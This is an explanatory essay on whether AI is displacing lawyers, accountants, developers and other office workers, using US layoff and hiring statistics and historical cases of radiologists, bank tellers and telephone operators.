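None of this gives up-to-date figures for lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers, and the main monthly statistics are too coarse to provide them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports payroll employment by industry, and accounts such as Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) are based on these figures. They count an accountant employed by a hospital under health care and a receptionist at an accounting firm under accounting. The official vacancy figures are also by industry.

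The bureau publishes unemployment by occupation each month, but only for broad groups. It puts accountants, project managers and marketers together with other managers and business staff, and lawyers with other professionals, including nurses and teachers. If accountants made up 5% of their group and their unemployment rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the group's rate would rise by a tenth of a percentage point, too small a change to distinguish from the survey's normal variation. National unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), but that rate is a very poor measure of unemployment in any one profession.

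More detailed sources also have gaps. The payroll study uses a 2010 classification that has no separate category for project managers. Official statistics put marketing managers in one category and group marketing specialists with market researchers in another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also list lawyers among the jobs with relatively low exposure, and bookkeeping and auditing clerks among those with relatively high exposure. Their result for "exposed occupations" may therefore describe accounting clerks better than lawyers.

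Employers' hiring plans rose by 36% in the first 11 months of 2026, but they are weak evidence of demand for professionals such as lawyers, because about 72% of the planned jobs were seasonal, such as delivering parcels before Christmas.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Its figures are the usual source for claims about how many jobs AI has already eliminated.

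| Period | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The 2025 count comes from BenefitsPRO (2025), the May figures from CME Group (2026), and the rest from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

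The number of job cuts attributed to AI rose by 160% in a year. AI's share of all cuts rose faster because other cuts fell. Much of that fall was in government, where announced cuts dropped by 92% after the mass dismissals of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Even the 2026 total equals fewer than one in a thousand American jobs.

The monthly figures are very uneven. The 16-fold jump from October to November must reflect announcements by a few large companies, since AI did not improve that much at office work in a month. Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, said in November that it would cut the workforce that makes and supplies its products by 20% to 30% by 2030, and named AI among the reasons. Consumer goods companies announced 16,807 job cuts that month, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790. The company's plan for the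 next four years, mostly outside white-collar work, appears to account for a large part of the month's total.

A company's stated reason for job cuts is weak evidence, even when the cuts are in offices. Challenger records what employers say without checking it. A chief executive who blames AI sounds more forward-looking to investors than one who blames falling sales or earlier overhiring. This is the "AI washing" that Altman described in February. Public hostility to AI can also create the opposite bias, by giving a company a reason to call the same cuts a reorganisation. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports sensible advice from Challenger and the labour data company Lightcast that a plan for AI-related cuts should name the work that AI will change, a detail that few headlines about layoffs include.

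Job cuts "because of AI" can mean three things: AI has taken over the work, the company needs money for AI, or its managers expect AI to take over the work later. Only in the first case has AI already displaced workers. Cisco's cuts in May seem to fit the second. What is known about Meta's cuts that month doesn't establish which tasks, if any, AI had taken over, and we can learn little about accountants or lawyers from either company's cuts.

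### Losing jobs without layoffs

Displacement includes people whom firms would have hired but didn't, and layoff counts don't include them. Suppose an accounting firm has 100 junior staff, and 20 of them leave each year for other jobs or promotions. The firm normally hires 20 replacements, but when AI takes over some of the junior work, it hires only 12.

| Time | Junior staff | Layoffs |
|---|---|---|
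| Start | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 92 | 0 |
| After two years | 86 | 0 |
| After three years | 80 | 0 |

A firm can cut a fifth of its junior jobs without laying anyone off by hiring fewer young people, and its senior staff may notice only a quieter office. The ADP data show a similar pattern, with fewer young people being hired and no rise in the number leaving. However, a shortage of clients would produce the same pattern.

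Unemployment statistics can miss these losses too. They classify unemployed people by their last job, so a law graduate whom no firm will hire does not count as an unemployed lawyer. If the graduate takes a job in a shop, the statistics count them as an employed shop assistant. Payroll records also leave out freelancers, whose clients can stop sending work without dismissing anyone.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a study of unemployment insurance claims in California that found signs of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with degrees. They describe its evidence as suggestive, but it is still a reason not to assume that slower hiring is the only change.

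### What the figures can show before August 2027

Employment data cannot yet show whether Suleyman's forecast is right. The newest payroll figures in the ADP study are from June 2026, four months after the interview and 14 months before the forecast window closes. He predicted that AI would automate tasks, and employment could hold steady while that happened or fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Even complete job figures for August 2027 would need to be combined with evidence of what people still do at work, such as the Danish surveys collect.

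The data are harder to reconcile with the version in the headlines, in which most white-collar jobs vanish by August 2027. For an exposed occupation to lose half its jobs between June 2026 and then, employment would have to shrink by almost 5% a month. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment had grown over the previous three and a half years. Slower hiring alone could not cause such a fall. If a fifth of staff leave each year and employers stop hiring completely, more than three quarters of the jobs remain after 14 months. Losing most white-collar jobs by the deadline would require layoffs large enough to be obvious in every source described here, including the crude ones.

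A smaller decline would take much longer to confirm. The bureau's detailed count of jobs by occupation refers to May of each year, combines three years of survey responses and usually comes out about a year later. The first count after the forecast window ends will be for May 2028.

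## Occupations whose main task was automated

Too little time has passed since ChatGPT's release to show what happens to a profession once a machine can do its main task. Outcomes varied in older cases. Switching machines eliminated most telephone operators' jobs, but American banks employed slightly more tellers in 2010 than before cash machines became common. Radiologists are doing well ten years after a famous warning that AI would make them unnecessary. The change is still under way for software developers, whose work Suleyman cited as his evidence in February.

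### Radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better than people within five years, or ten at most, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in Fortune.

The ten years have now passed. American radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, about when a student who started medical school in 2016 despite Hinton's prediction would have finished training. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had increased its radiology staff by 55% since the prediction, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The Mayo Clinic is probably not typical, though. Its radiology staff grew by about 5% a year, while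 the American College of Radiology expects the number of radiologists to grow by 26% over 30 years, which is less than 1% a year.

AI does a good deal of work on scans. Some products move urgent chest X-rays to the front of the queue, and others mark suspicious areas on breast scans or sharpen blurry images. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists ten such products chosen at random, none of which patients can legally use on their own. The essay argues that anyone who replaced radiologists would still have to pay them and would probably be sued. The sample is small, and a language model chose and classified the products, but the legal point does not depend on the sample.

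Regulation still requires a radiologist to be involved, but a hospital could meet that requirement by having fewer radiologists approve more scans each. The Mayo Clinic instead hired about 140 more radiologists, so either demand for scans grew at least as fast as AI saved time, or AI saved little time. Regulation and demand together seem to explain why the clinic needed more radiologists, and either might change.

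Hinton told The New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he now expected AI and radiologists to interpret most scans together, with AI making the doctors "a whole lot more efficient".

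Suleyman's clarification in June 2026 was similar to Hinton's, but Hinton's excuse is weaker because he drew the conclusion about jobs himself when he said people should stop training radiologists. Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The advice could have been bad even if the prediction had come true on time, since a hospital may still need radiologists after a machine can read scans better than they can.

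### Bank tellers

Handing out cash was once a large part of a bank teller's job. The United States had about 100,000 cash machines in 1995 and about 400,000 in 2010. Yet the number of tellers grew from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010, according to David Autor, who reported the figures in 2015 and drew on work by the economist James Bessen.

According to Bessen, cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The average city branch had 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, while the number of city branches rose by 43%. On these figures, every 100 branches with 2,000 tellers became 143 branches with 1,859. Without the new branches, there would have been only 1,300 tellers. Tellers also spent more of their time advising customers and selling them loans and credit cards.

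Bank tellers are probably the best-known example of automation sparing jobs, but the example is weaker than it sounds. Total American employment grew by roughly 40% between 1980 and 2010, so tellers became a smaller share of the workforce even as their number rose. States and then Congress also relaxed the rules on where banks could open branches, so some of the new branches would have opened even if cash machines had never been introduced.

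The number of tellers then fell to about 350,000 by 2023, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Demand for branches had kept tellers employed while banks were expanding, but tellers lost their jobs when customers started to bank online and on their phones and banks closed branches.

Cash machines took over one of the bank teller's tasks, but customers no longer needed to visit a teller once they could bank on their phones. Accountants could lose work in the same way if small clients use AI to prepare their accounts instead of paying an accounting firm.

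### Telephone operators

Telephone operators lost their main task to mechanical switching. They had connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and local calls involved little other work. With mechanical switching, each customer had a dial that controlled equipment at the exchange, which made the connection without an operator.

AT&T, which ran most of the American network, had good reason to want mechanical switching. An exchange with *N* subscribers has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible connections, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 subscribers and 50 million for 10,000, so operators had more positions to learn as a network grew. Inventors developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T began to adopt it only in the late 1910s, and the whole process took nearly a century, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021). Operators once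 made up more than half of the company's workforce.

Between 1920 and 1940, the company mechanised exchanges serving over half of the national network, one city at a time. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses the staggered dates to compare cities that had switched with similar cities that had not. Its data cover almost 3,000 cities, 332 of which had begun to switch by 1940. Smaller cities usually switched all at once, which makes the effect easy to see.

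The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50% to 80% immediately after a city switched. Operator work had provided only about 2% of this group's jobs at any one time, but turnover was high, so the change may have eliminated a potential first job for 10% to 15% of the women in the largest age groups.

Young women who came of working age after the change were still just as likely to have a job. More of them became typists and secretaries, which paid about as well, and some took lower-paid work such as serving food. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages fell, though wage records from the period are limited. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, so employers seem to have found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire.

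Women who were already operators did worse. Ten years later, those in cities that had automated the work were less likely to be employed than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Older operators were especially likely to leave the workforce. Many women changed their names when they married, so the study tracked them by matching census records with family trees from a genealogy website.

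Americans went on to make far more telephone calls, but the extra demand created almost no work for local operators because machines had completely taken over connecting local calls. Experienced operators suffered most, whereas the shortfall in the recent American payroll data is among beginners. Those data can't show whether today's graduates are finding an equivalent of the typing jobs.

### Software developers

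In February, Suleyman claimed that engineers already produced most of their code with AI's help. This was roughly right for the leading technology companies, and AI's share has risen since. At Google, AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers review this code. By September 2026, AI was completing 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, and between 80% and 90% at OpenAI and Anthropic (Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026)).

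TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that AI wrote a smaller share at Microsoft, Suleyman's company, in April 2025, when Satya Nadella put it at 20% to 30% of the code in some projects. Microsoft's chief technology officer expected 95% within five years.

DeepMind also found that AI had completed only 11.9% of merge requests, which are proposals to add changes to the shared code, with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. According to Huxiu, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote important parts by hand in the other 88.1%. If the 91.3% and 88.1% figures cover the same changes, AI wrote at least 79% of them with people steering (91.3 + 88.1 − 100).

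Neither figure measures full automation exactly. DeepMind counts a change as autonomous even if a developer did some work by giving two instructions and then accepting the result. The 88.1% includes changes for which a developer gave three short instructions and may have saved a week. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, concludes that parts of AI research and development are becoming automated "but humans remain involved", and that the process as a whole had not accelerated significantly. In late November, however, DeepMind's head said the latest models performed strongly partly because AI had helped design, build and test them.

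*Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on its own research staff, states that by mid-August AI agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. This figure measures running time, not useful output, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still counts as a full day. The typical researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. That is about as much as a salary, so for now this way of working is expensive for anyone who pays those prices.

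Over the previous six months, people had intervened to help the agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced, and people still chose the research priorities and judged the results.

One small example in the report fits Suleyman's distinction between tasks and jobs well, because AI took over most of a task and the people who had done it moved to different work. Several OpenAI teams used to hold regular sessions to help colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took these problems to AI, and one team stopped the sessions and now spends the time improving other systems.

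### Why more code has not meant much more software

Besides writing code, producing software requires someone to decide what to build, check that it works and release it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) finds that large gains in coding have led to much smaller gains in released software, because these human steps limit how much gets released. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so when AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to people, firms use only about 0.25% more AI relative to people, because one is a poor replacement for the other.

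A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose AI effort *A* and human effort *H* are equally important and both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25,

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

| AI effort | Human effort | Software produced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |

Doubling the AI's contribution raises output by 21%, and unlimited code beyond that adds only another five percentage points. Output rises far more if the amount people get done also doubles. The equal weights are an assumption, so the true limit could be higher or lower. The estimate is also based on the tools and companies in the study, so it may change as AI gets better at testing and planning.

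This helps developers in one way, because employers can't replace the human part with more AI. But customers also have to want the extra software. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. People have only so many hours a day for their phones, so demand for apps may be close to its limit. Much software is written for businesses, whose demand could be far more elastic, and the marketplace data don't measure that demand.

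### Developers' jobs

The labour market for developers has split by experience. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (October 2026) reported that American vacancies for software developers were up 15%, with senior and AI-related jobs leading the recovery. Employment of young developers had fallen by 20%. The rise in vacancies does not cancel out that fall, because vacancies are unfilled jobs and were recovering from a low point.

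A report a month later was slightly less positive. In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026) concluded that demand for engineers had stalled, using data on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies and on the job changes of 124 million professionals. The two reports may differ because many developers work outside the technology industry, for employers such as banks and hospitals. Demand for designers was at a record low, while product managers, who decide what a team should build, were doing well. This would make sense if easier coding makes their decisions more valuable. Suleyman named project managers, who mainly keep work on schedule, rather than product managers, although the jobs overlap.

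So far, the tasks left to humans have mattered most for developers. They protect people who can judge and direct the AI's work more than they protect people hired mainly to write code. This could change because AI only recently began writing most of the code at these companies, and the share it completes alone may rise quickly. DeepMind's 11.9% has no published earlier figure for comparison.

The case also fits Suleyman's forecast less well than he suggested. Coding is the professional work in which AI has advanced furthest, and DeepMind has some of the best models and many people who know how to use them. If people there were still steering most changes seven months after the interview, ordinary law firms and accounting departments seem unlikely to fully automate most of their tasks by August 2027. However, DeepMind's code is unusually difficult and mistakes in it can have serious consequences,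 so people may supervise AI there more closely than they would on a simple company website.

### Why these cases cannot settle what happens to lawyers and accountants

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of demand, regulation, remaining tasks and completeness of automation, especially when several occur together. These cases are also well known because something striking happened in them. A random sample would include many unremarkable occupations in which a machine took over a task and employment gradually rose or fell for unrelated reasons.

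Lawyers and accountants do not match any one of the four occupations. An auditor's signature has legal force, as a radiologist's report does. Recording transactions is closer to a telephone operator's work of connecting calls, since software can do nearly all of it. Lower costs may bring in more business for accountants who advise small firms, as they did for bank branches. One accountant may do all three kinds of work in a week, so people can choose the comparison that suits their view, such as radiologists for reassurance or operators for alarm.

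The answer also depends on the period studied. A study of bank tellers that ended in 2010 would have found no harm from automation, but more than a third of their jobs disappeared between 2010 and 2023. The number of telephone operators was still growing in 1910, about 20 years after mechanical switching was invented. Radiologists have had ten years of modern AI and developers only about four, so it would be unwise to treat either outcome as final.

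Another reason for caution is that AI can do tasks from many occupations. Mechanical switching could connect calls but could not type letters, so young women who would have become operators could become typists. A language model can draft a contract, prepare accounts, write code and plan a marketing campaign. If all these occupations need fewer beginners at the same time, a graduate who can't find work in one may not find it in the others either. Feigenbaum and Gross found that displacement did more damage when young women had fewer alternatives, such as in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression. A broad fall in demand for office workers could be closer to those conditions than to the general pattern.

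They give some reasons to expect the opposite. Switching machines were built specifically to replace operators and did so abruptly, whereas AI often helps people with their work. Few single uses of AI today threaten as large a group as the operators. Their share of women's employment was similar to the share of all American workers who are now cashiers or customer service staff. AI might therefore affect many more occupations than mechanical switching did, but each one more gradually.

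Cash machines and mechanical switches also did much the same task for decades, which gave people time to move into work the machines couldn't do. AI's abilities keep growing, so a junior lawyer who moves from drafting contracts to checking AI's drafts may have to move again when AI becomes good at checking. Nobody in the four cases had to retrain that often.
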